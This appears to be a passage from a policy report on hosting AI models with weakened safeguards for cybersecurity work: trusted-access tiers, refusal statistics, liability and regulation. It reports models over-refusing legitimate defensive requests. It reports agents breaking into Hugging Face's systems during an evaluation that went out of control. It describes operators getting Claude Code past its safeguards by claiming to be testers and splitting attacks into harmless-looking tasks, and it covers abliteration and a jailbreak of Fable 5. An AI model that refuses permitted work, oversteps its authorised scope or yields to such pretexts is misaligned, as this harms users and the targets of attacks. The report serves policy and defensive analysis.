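| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies and governments | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models | Identity or organisation check; a hardware key for individuals |
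| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals on newer models, plus the specialised GPT-5.6 Cyber | Review of the organisation and its intended work |

GPT-6 Cyber needs a further approval on top of Daybreak Red. The higher tiers are much more permissive. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95% of advanced security requests, compared with 1.5% for the standard GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model*.

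Approved customers still face some restrictions. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and physical damage in every tier, and its safeguards for biology stay on. In an email about the programme on September 2, 2026, Anthropic said it would also keep blocking ransomware development, whatever a customer's status. OpenAI's original programme, described in its *Trusted Access for Cyber*, also kept its bans on stealing data, creating malware and testing systems without permission.

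Both companies also continue to monitor approved users. Anthropic's programme normally requires customers to accept data retention and human review of automated flags. Organisations already exempt from retention for Fable or Mythos can use the programme internally with zero data retention (ZDR). Amazon Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of flags, so for now Anthropic offers the programme there only to these exempt organisations. Daybreak approval doesn't include ZDR, and a project must set up Private Safety Processing before using GPT-6 Cyber with ZDR.

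Ordinary approval covers only a customer's own systems, so a penetration testing firm needs a second approval from Anthropic to work for clients. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. The firm's staff may then use Claude on a client's behalf, but the client may see only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic doesn't yet accept products that let a firm's customers prompt the model. OpenAI bars Daybreak users from reselling access, but its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a separate programme in which approved partners build either tier into their products and services. These rules limit how many parties stand between the developer and the person typing, a number that anonymous resellers and routers increase.

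OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders* reports thousands of defenders across 2,000 approved organisations, so the programme is more than a pilot. To judge how well OpenAI's checks work, a host would need to know how many applicants OpenAI rejected and how many approved users later turned out to be attackers.

#### Rejections and appeals

Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access within two days and for Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, ideally with better evidence, and approved customers can use a form to report a wrongly blocked request. An earlier October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for rejection that have little to do with an applicant's honesty. For example, the company considers whether a government could compel an organisation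 to hand over its access, and is more cautious about firms that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police.

OpenAI's process is harder to challenge. Its support staff can't overturn a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it. In a forum thread called *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, an applicant says they passed the identity check but were still rejected, and that support told them it could neither find the cause nor escalate the case. The applicant also says Anthropic verified them at once. Another user, in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, lost access one day after getting it. OpenAI has admitted that it removed some individuals' access because of its own technical error, and it asked them to reapply with no guarantee of approval.

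A few forum posts can't show how common such mistakes are. Hosts also have a reason not to explain a failed check in detail, since the explanation would help a fraudster pass the next one. But a host can have a second person review the decision without revealing its methods. It could also tell the applicant which broad category caused the failure, such as the document, the employer or the proposed work.

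### The cost of blocking defenders

Defenders without special access face many refusals. Saebo and colleagues counted explanations and proofs of concept rated 1 or 2 as safe, which gave them 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones. Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request but also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones. The three open-weight models almost never refused anything.

How bad these results look depends partly on which requests a developer considers risky. GPT-6 Astra refused all 157 requests for lower-risk proofs of concept but only five of the 430 requests to find and explain a flaw. A developer that considers every proof of concept risky would call that nearly perfect. Opus 5.5's results are harder to defend because it refused close to half of the requests to find and explain a flaw, which is ordinary work for anyone who maintains software. The older Opus 4.8 refused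 93.0% of the requests for lower-risk proofs of concept but only 75.8% of those for higher-risk ones, a pattern that no policy would justify.

Nearly all of these refusals (99.5%) came from the companies' filters rather than the models themselves. The filters stopped the request or passed it to another model. A developer, or any host that relies on its own classifier, can therefore loosen the restrictions for a verified customer by changing a filter, without training a new model or removing anything from the weights.

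Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied requests from people who were certainly defenders. They used 2,390 prompts from an American competition in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. The models refused to help or gave a watered-down answer on 12.2% of the prompts, with higher rates for securing a system's settings (43.8%) and analysing malware (34.3%). They refused prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as prompts without them.

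The models refused 21.8% of prompts in which students mentioned that they had permission, compared with 11.6% of the others. When Campbell and colleagues removed the mention of permission from the same prompts, refusals fell to 13.7%, so the wording seems to have caused much of the gap. Attackers often claim to have permission, and the models may have learned to distrust the claim. All three models date from 2024, so the exact rates are out of date, but Opus 5.5's reaction to similar explanations suggests that the problem persists.

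Refusing legitimate security work does the most harm during an attack. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security evaluation that went out of control. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate, so the company had to switch to the open-weight GLM-5.2. In *The safety penalty* (2026), Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the American network company Cisco, uses this case to argue that every refusal delays defenders but not attackers. Most companies could not have switched as quickly as Hugging Face, whose business is hosting open models.

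Cisco Talos complains that new models such as Anthropic's Fable are better at hacking than earlier models but even more restricted. Fable 5's customers had already complained about refusals in June. Talos gives no figures for the time lost to refusals or for attacks that succeeded because of them, so the extent of the harm is currently a guess. It sensibly advises companies to start by measuring how often their models refuse.

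### The spies who claimed to be testers

Anthropic has good reason to distrust people who say they are defenders. In November 2025, it reported that a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security firm and were running defensive tests. They also divided the attacks into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making only a handful of decisions in each attack. The group breached a few of its targets.

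Anthropic detected the group from its behaviour in mid-September 2025, but only after the attacks had begun. Over the next ten days, the company worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them and warned the organisations affected.

An identity check would probably have slowed the group down without stopping it, because a state can supply a registered company and employees with real passports. Proving that the targets had authorised the testing would have been much harder. Thirty organisations would have had to confirm that they had ordered a test, and a few phone calls would have exposed the lie. The group might have declared a genuine client instead, but then its requests would have gone beyond the declared scope.

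The case also shows the limits of relying on a model's own refusals. The group used a false story to get past Claude's safeguards. It would not have needed one with a model whose safeguards had been removed.

The Hugging Face delay and the spies' 30 targets should not be weighed against each other, because the two cases concern different decisions. Hugging Face was a well-known company asking for help with its own systems, which a host could have verified in advance. The spies relied on a claim that no one had checked. A host that checks such claims before an emergency can help a company like Hugging Face and still refuse the spies.

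### Stripped models as research tools

Sellers of stripped models would rather drop verification. One of them, Abliteration.ai, argues that it does a poor job of separating good use from bad and shuts out small providers. The second point is partly true. Anthropic admits small testing firms without accreditation to Red Team Access if they have been registered for a year, have public information about their services, and can provide a recent example of their work and at least two certified testers. A tester who works alone can't meet the last condition, however skilled, and can get only Defense Access.

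Identity is weak evidence of purpose, as the spies' case suggests, so a host should also ask for proof of authority and watch behaviour. That weakness doesn't support the sellers' conclusion that a host should ask for nothing. A label such as "for red teams" describes the customers a seller hopes for, but it isn't a control because nobody checks whether the buyer is one of them.

Cracken AI, a security company, wants safeguard-stripped models for its own authorised attacks. An agent that never refuses can do more of a security test by itself. The company's paper, *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, argues that refusal training ignores the difference between fields where a request may be legitimate and fields where it rarely is. The study does not measure how much time defenders lose to refusals, but it shows that a developer can remove some refusals and keep others. On the company's own test, a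 modified Kimi K2 refused 7% of hacking requests, down from 100%, but still refused all requests for explicit content and 75% of those about violence.

Removing only a model's refusals of hacking requests would suit a host that wants to serve security customers without also helping people who want to build bombs. The edit worked much less well on established tests, where refusals of cybercrime requests fell only from 88% to 51%. It also affected other subjects, with refusals about privacy violations dropping from 100% to 44% on the company's own test. Most of the other 23 models either resisted the edit or lost refusals on all subjects. Even a model that has lost only its hacking refusals is still just as useful to a malicious hacker.

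Saebo and colleagues' tests support Zabihi and Pelaseyed's evidence that ordinary open models seldom refuse security work. The original GLM-5.3 refused none of 1,290 requests, including 430 for working exploits, while DeepSeek refused five and MiMo ten. Hugging Face also solved its problem with an ordinary open model, so defenders may not need a safeguard-stripped one for most of this work.

The same results weaken the case for banning stripped models from security work, since attackers can use ordinary ones too. A host can still offer a record of who its customers are. That record will matter more if companies adopt one of Talos's suggestions, a gateway that automatically sends any request the main model refuses to a less restricted one. Most requests reaching the second model's host would then have been refused once already. Many would be legitimate, but the host would have even more reason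 than usual to know who sent them. Talos wants safeguards on such models, provided the defending organisation controls them.

### Legal protection for good-faith research

Some researchers study the AI models themselves, for example by trying to get dangerous answers out of them. This usually breaks the terms of service, so researchers risk losing their accounts or being sued for work that makes the models safer.

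In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues ask AI developers to make two promises to protect good-faith research. The first is not to sue over such research if it follows the developer's rules for reporting flaws. Because a developer can also end a project by closing the researcher's account, the second is either to let independent bodies such as universities help decide who deserves protected access or to give suspended researchers a fair appeal.

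American law partly protects good-faith security research. Since 2022, the Department of Justice has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for such research under the country's main anti-hacking law. The research must aim to find or fix a flaw and avoid harming the public. But the policy doesn't bind state prosecutors, foreign governments or a company that wants to sue. It also covers tests for security flaws more clearly than other tests, such as whether a chatbot gives racist answers. In 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for AI research from the law against breaking digital locks, partly because it thought researchers' difficulties came mostly from companies' control of their own platforms. If that is right, companies can remove many of those difficulties themselves.

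Attackers may claim the same protection, so a host can base it on conduct instead of job titles. Its terms could cover anyone who uses their own account, leaves other people's data alone, stops once they have shown the flaw, and reports it privately before making it public. The host could still suspend an account while it investigates, then restore it if the researcher kept to the rules. The protection can cover only tests of the host's own service, because a host cannot permit an attack on somebody else's server. A researcher who uses a model to write an exploit still needs the server owner's permission to run it there.

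### Three applicants

Suppose a host serves a large open-weight model that has been stripped of its safeguards and can write working exploits. Three customers apply for access, and each says they do security research.

The first is a penetration testing firm with 40 staff, a professional accreditation and a long list of clients. The host looks up the accreditation in the public register, calls the firm on the number listed there and asks to see the agreement for its next job. Everything matches, so the host approves named employees, gives each one a separate short-lived credential, and asks the firm to declare the scope of every test. It keeps flagged text for 30 days and asks for the client's authorisation on one job in ten, chosen at random. An employee who lied on five jobs would have about a 41% chance of being caught (1 − 0.9⁵), which is probably enough to worry someone with a career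 to lose.

The second applicant works alone and has no company or certificates, but software makers have publicly credited her with finding three flaws. The host checks her passport and asks her to post a code from the account where she announced those findings, to confirm that the record is hers. Her history shows skill and some years of responsible behaviour, but it doesn't give her authority over anyone's systems. The host approves proofs of concept for software she runs herself, and lets her develop exploits only on an isolated test machine that it supplies. It sets a modest spending limit and reviews the arrangement after 60 days. If she preferred to keep her legal name private, the host could accept the link to her public record alone and not allow exploit development.

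The third account has a disposable email address, a prepaid card and a profile that reads "red team". The host asks for an identity document or any public record of past work and gets no reply. This person may be honest, but the host has no evidence of it and nobody to contact if something goes wrong. The host refuses access to the stripped model and offers an ordinary one with a classifier that blocks proofs of concept and exploits.

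All three then ask about the PHP flaw.

| Request | Testing firm | Independent researcher | Anonymous account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the flaw | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Write a proof of concept that crashes PHP | Yes | Yes, for software she runs | No |
| Write an exploit that takes over a server | Yes, for a system in a declared test | Only on the host's test machine | No |

The anonymous customer can probably get the exploit from another host, or from an ordinary open model on a rented server. Refusing still does little harm to an honest customer, because the explanation is enough to decide whether to patch, and the customer can return with evidence at any time. The firm's approval can also be withdrawn. If one of its accounts starts asking at three in the morning for help inside a network that no declared test covers, the host should suspend that credential before calling the firm.

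## Acting on abuse and who is answerable for it

Suspending a stray credential takes seconds. Deciding whom else to tell, and who has to answer for any damage already done, takes much longer.

### What a host can do

The table lists a host's main responses, from the mildest to those that involve outsiders. Most work less well when the user can open an account elsewhere.

| Response | Records it needs | Effect if the user can move to another host |
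|---|---|---|
| Warn the customer | A flag and contact details | The user has time to leave |
| Throttle the account | Request counts per account | The user splits the work between hosts |
| Suspend the account | A link between the misuse and one account or user | The user loses a little time and money |
| Withdraw the model | Test results; nothing about individuals | Customers follow the model to another host |
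| Preserve evidence | Text or flags that still exist | The record ends when the user leaves |
| Report to the authorities | An identity or payment record, ideally with text | The report keeps its value |
| Alert other hosts | Details that another host can match | Only hosts that take part can act |

A warning works best on people who have made a mistake or don't know what is happening in their account. For example, a company may not know that a thief is using its API key until it receives a warning.

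Throttling, which caps how fast an account can send requests, slows down people who need to send many requests but barely affects someone who needs one working exploit. At 60 requests an hour, a scammer who wants 3,000 messages has to wait 50 hours. Opening accounts at two more hosts with the same cap cuts the wait to about 17 hours.

Suspension stops both of them if the host can identify them. If they come through a reseller that attaches no user codes, the host must either cut off everyone using the reseller's account or cut off no one. Suspended users also come back, as the operator of the hidden biology platform did within days.

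Withdrawing a model takes it away from honest customers too, but it makes sense when the problem is the model itself, for example if testing shows that a model listed in the catalogue for role-play gives accurate help with nerve agents.

Before acting on an account, a host should preserve the evidence, because routine deletion continues during an investigation. It can copy the text, flags and billing data to separate storage and record a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. Under zero data retention (ZDR), there is no text to copy. If the contract allows, the host could start keeping that account's text and leave the account open for a few days to learn what the user wants. This is hard to justify with a safeguard-stripped model, because it will keep helping the user in the meantime.

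For most crimes, American law lets a host decide whether to report what it has seen. British Columbia's planned lawsuit against OpenAI shows the risk of not reporting, but a host that reported every violent prompt would mostly report people writing fiction. A host could set a threshold for reporting in advance, such as a named target plus a date or a weapon. A report is much less useful without a name or a payment record, and a host that accepts disposable email addresses and prepaid cards may have neither.

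### Alerting other hosts

A host can share the traces of a confirmed abuser, such as payment details or a stolen key, without handing over any conversations. The large developers already do some of this. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promises to tell government officials quickly about significant patterns of misuse and to show them its threat reports before publication. It will also take part in a clearinghouse that an executive order created in June. The clearinghouse coordinates finding and fixing software flaws, so a small host won't learn from it which customers others have banned.

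Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common score for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. The draft rates a jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. A host could use the same criteria to decide which reports of misuse to handle first. A stripped model on open sale would always score high on the last two, because anyone with an account can use it and the seller advertises it, so its total would depend on the model's abilities.

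Automatically blocking people because another host banned them would spread mistakes. Suppose ten hosts each wrongly suspend 1% of honest security researchers in a year, independently of one another. A researcher who uses all ten has a 9.6% chance of at least one wrongful suspension (1 − 0.99¹⁰). If every host copies the others' bans, the researcher has a 9.6% chance of losing all ten accounts. It is much safer for a host to treat another host's alert as a reason to review the account.

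### Who answers for the harm

The customer who commits the crime is the easiest person to hold responsible. The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud. It creates no new offence for hosts. A host that deliberately helped with a particular crime could be charged with aiding it, but selling a general tool to strangers is normally not enough.

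A host's abuse flags can become evidence of what it knew, so a cautious lawyer has some reason to recommend keeping none. However, courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

A victim might instead sue for negligence or over a defective product. American hosts may try to rely on Section 230, the law that shields online services from liability for content that other people provide. That defence looks doubtful for a model's answers because the host's own machines generate them, but the courts have not settled the question.

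The person who modified the model may be liable too. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The EU's new product liability rules cover software placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and treat anyone who substantially modifies a product outside its maker's control as a manufacturer. Because the rules exempt free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity, a hobbyist who uploads a stripped model may be exempt, but a company that strips a model and sells access to it probably isn't. The victim would still have to show that the model was defective and that the defect caused the injury, which is difficult when the injury also depended on a criminal's choices.

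The original developer can argue that somebody else removed the model's safeguards, and a router can argue that it only passed the request along, though this is less convincing if the router chose the host. Casper and colleagues note that open models are often modified and redistributed in many stages across different countries, which makes it hard to tell who is accountable. Suppose a Chinese developer trained the model, an anonymous uploader removed its safeguards, a Californian host served it and a user in Brazil committed fraud with it. The victim's lawyer would probably start with the host, because it has a known address and some money. The host's contracts don't bind the victim, though they may let the host recover its costs from its customer.

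### The EU's one-third threshold

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, usually the company that trained it. Providers must document the model, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy on copyright. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Open-weight models can be exempt from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

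Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies another party's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that figure, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. The new provider's documentation duties cover only the modification.

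Stripping a model comes nowhere near these limits. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per weight per token. Fine-tuning GLM-5.3, with its 753 billion weights, on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each would take at most:

6 × (7.53 × 10¹¹) × 10⁷ ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁹ operations

Even the lower limit is more than 700 times that. Abliteration involves no training, so somebody could remove every refusal from a model without becoming its provider under the guidelines, while a company that trained the same model for months on harmless legal documents might well become one. Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to how dangerous a modification is. A host that only serves the modified model doesn't meet the one-third test either, though it may have other duties if it builds the model into a product.

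The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the rules began have until August 2, 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems, but it did not propose changing these dates.

### American rules

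The June order sets up voluntary testing before release, in which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order says that this section does not authorise mandatory licensing. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework that followed in August covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and does not clearly define either term. The framework also says that it should not be read as restricting open models after their release.

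The White House does not plan to publish the framework, and Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that much of the industry does not know which models it covers. It is unclear, for example, whether it covers a model made by a host that removes the safeguards from an open model and keeps the modified weights private, as Abliteration.ai does. The modified version is closed in the sense that nobody else can download it. Because the framework is voluntary, whether it covers such models matters little for now.

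Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI policy for the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3". Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in 2025 the White House discussed an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach. As Axios describes it, that liability would have covered security failures rather than customers' crimes.

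Child sexual abuse material is the main exception to this light treatment. Once online services know of apparent material, federal law requires them to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit that passes reports to the police, and then preserve it for a year. A first deliberate failure to report can bring a fine of up to $850,000, or $600,000 for services with fewer than 100 million monthly users. The duty extends to companies that offer the public "computer storage or processing services", which seems to describe a model host. But the law does not require companies to search for the material, and its definition covers images and video, so most purely written role-play falls outside it.

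State laws reach hosts in narrower ways. Pillsbury, a law firm, notes that New York and California have passed a series of laws on frontier models, but the best known of these bind companies that train very large models. A California law on deepfake pornography, AB 621, comes closer to covering hosts. A company that supplies a service to a deepfake pornography site risks liability if it doesn't stop within 30 days of receiving evidence, so the host of an image model needs someone to read the complaints it receives. These laws may not stay in force, because a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily override some state rules on AI.

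### Customer identity rules for the cloud

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify the identity of foreign customers (Commerce Department, 2024). The proposal, which stemmed from a 2021 order, would probably have covered a cloud company that rents processors to someone running a safeguard-stripped model. It is less clear whether it would have covered an API that sells only the model's answers.

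The i2Coalition (2024), which represents hosting companies, objected that the definition of the services had no coherent scope and that the plan ignored how little some providers, such as resellers, can learn about customers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) argued that programmes to deter abuse would work better than identity checks, and asked for a study of the cost to small businesses. ITIF, a technology think tank, supported the aim in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) but expected the measures to be ineffective. The case of the spies who posed as testers gives these critics some support, but identity checks do more than monitoring alone to keep banned customers from returning.

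The proposal seems to have stalled. A March 2025 copy of AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed it as not enacted. In January 2026 the House tried another route, voting 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The act would let Commerce control remote use of restricted technology, which it could not easily do before because it did not count cloud services as exports. The bill then went to the Senate's banking committee.

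The Commerce Department has brought back customer checks through its control over chips. A January rule in the Federal Register (2026) lets certain chips go to China only if the recipient screens its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. The department went further in November by requiring a licence for advanced chips meant for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China and other countries under American arms embargoes, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The data centres must investigate who owns their customers, as Johnson reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

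The November rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips abroad. A host that follows it may know who owns a large customer without knowing what that customer asks a model to do. The rule doesn't cover someone who sends a few hundred prompts to a safeguard-stripped model, because that uses far too little computing power.

### Checks in proportion to the risk

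Some counterterrorism specialists want hosts to check customers who run stripped models at scale, and to check bigger customers more closely. The cost looks manageable. Suppose a host charges $5 per million tokens. It could skip extra checks for customers who use less than a million tokens a month ($5) and verify the identity of those who use more. Customers who use over 100 million tokens a month ($500) would also have to describe their product and show that they can block individual users.

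If a host spends $2 checking each of 900 customers in the middle group and $200 checking each of 100 in the top one, the checks cost $21,800. Those 1,000 customers pay at least $54,500 a month between them, so the checks cost less than two weeks of their fees. The figures are invented, but the checks would have to cost many times more to threaten the business.

A threshold based on volume misses dangerous users who make little use of the model. A person who asks 300 questions, at 3,000 tokens each, uses 900,000 tokens and spends $4.50 without being checked. Checks on high-volume customers would catch the operator of a scam network or an anonymous reseller, but they would miss a teenager planning an attack alone, and hosting probably makes the most difference to that kind of user. A host of a stripped model that can write working exploits therefore has good reason to verify everyone. Verifying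 the other 9,000 customers would cost another $18,000.

Privacy is a stronger objection to identity checks than cost. A host that holds both passports and prompts can connect a named person to their questions about an illness or a government, and so can anyone who steals the data. The host can reduce this risk by having an outside company check the document and return only a confirmation and a reference number. That still excludes people who can't safely identify themselves to anyone, such as a dissident who uses an uncensored model because ordinary ones avoid political subjects. The host could still let these people use a small model that can do little harm.

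Customers can also move to a host in a country with no such rule. A router makes this almost effortless, so a rule that covered hosts but not routers would be easy to avoid. If the rule also barred American routers from sending requests for stripped models to hosts that don't check anyone, users would have to find the foreign host and pay it directly. Casual criminals might not bother, and stopping them could be worthwhile even though determined ones would still get through.

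Checks on a host's customers do not affect anyone who runs the model privately. They are therefore fairly pointless for a model that fits on a laptop, because abusers can run it themselves for free and only honest customers will show their documents. Most people would have to rent chips to run a model the size of Kimi K3, so the company renting out the chips could check its customers. The 2024 proposal would have required roughly this for foreign customers.

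### The June suspension, and models with many hosts

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to bar all foreign nationals from using either model. The ban included foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The order relied on the Commerce Department's export powers, Kahn reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order the first known American export control on a particular frontier model.

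A report from Amazon researchers prompted the order. They had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which the order did not cover. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding. It also complained that the government gave no details of its concern in the order, and said that powers to block a model should come from a transparent process set out in law.

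Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after June 26. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raised more false alarms in ordinary programming work.

The episode shows that a government can switch off a centrally served model within hours, even if customers also reach it through three large clouds. This power is blunt, but identity checks might have made the order much less disruptive, because a host that knew its customers' nationalities could have kept serving Americans. Companies that had built products on Fable 5 had to find every place where their software called it, and Greenberg Traurig advised them to make sure no intermediary was still sending it requests.

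Giving the same order to one company would not have the same result for an open-weight model. The government could tell American hosts to stop serving the model and American hubs to stop distributing it. Casper and colleagues accept that ending service can make a model much less accessible, but hosts abroad could continue, and so could anyone who had renamed a modified copy. Anthropic put its new classifier in front of every Fable 5 user, whereas each host of an open model would have to install one separately, and a seller of stripped models might not want to.

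American export rules have so far not restricted published weights. The January 2025 control on weights covered only closed models, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Four months later, Commerce said it would not enforce certain new requirements of the rule containing that control. Officials also considered putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, which would have cut off American access to them without a licence. They had not done so by October 2026, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

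An order to American hosts and cloud providers would have the most effect on very large models such as Kimi K3. Casual users would have fewer and less convenient ways to use these models, at least until foreign hosts took over the demand. Those hosts would need data-centre chips, many of which are subject to American export controls. If a stripped model can run on a laptop, the same order would close some websites, but every downloaded copy would still work.
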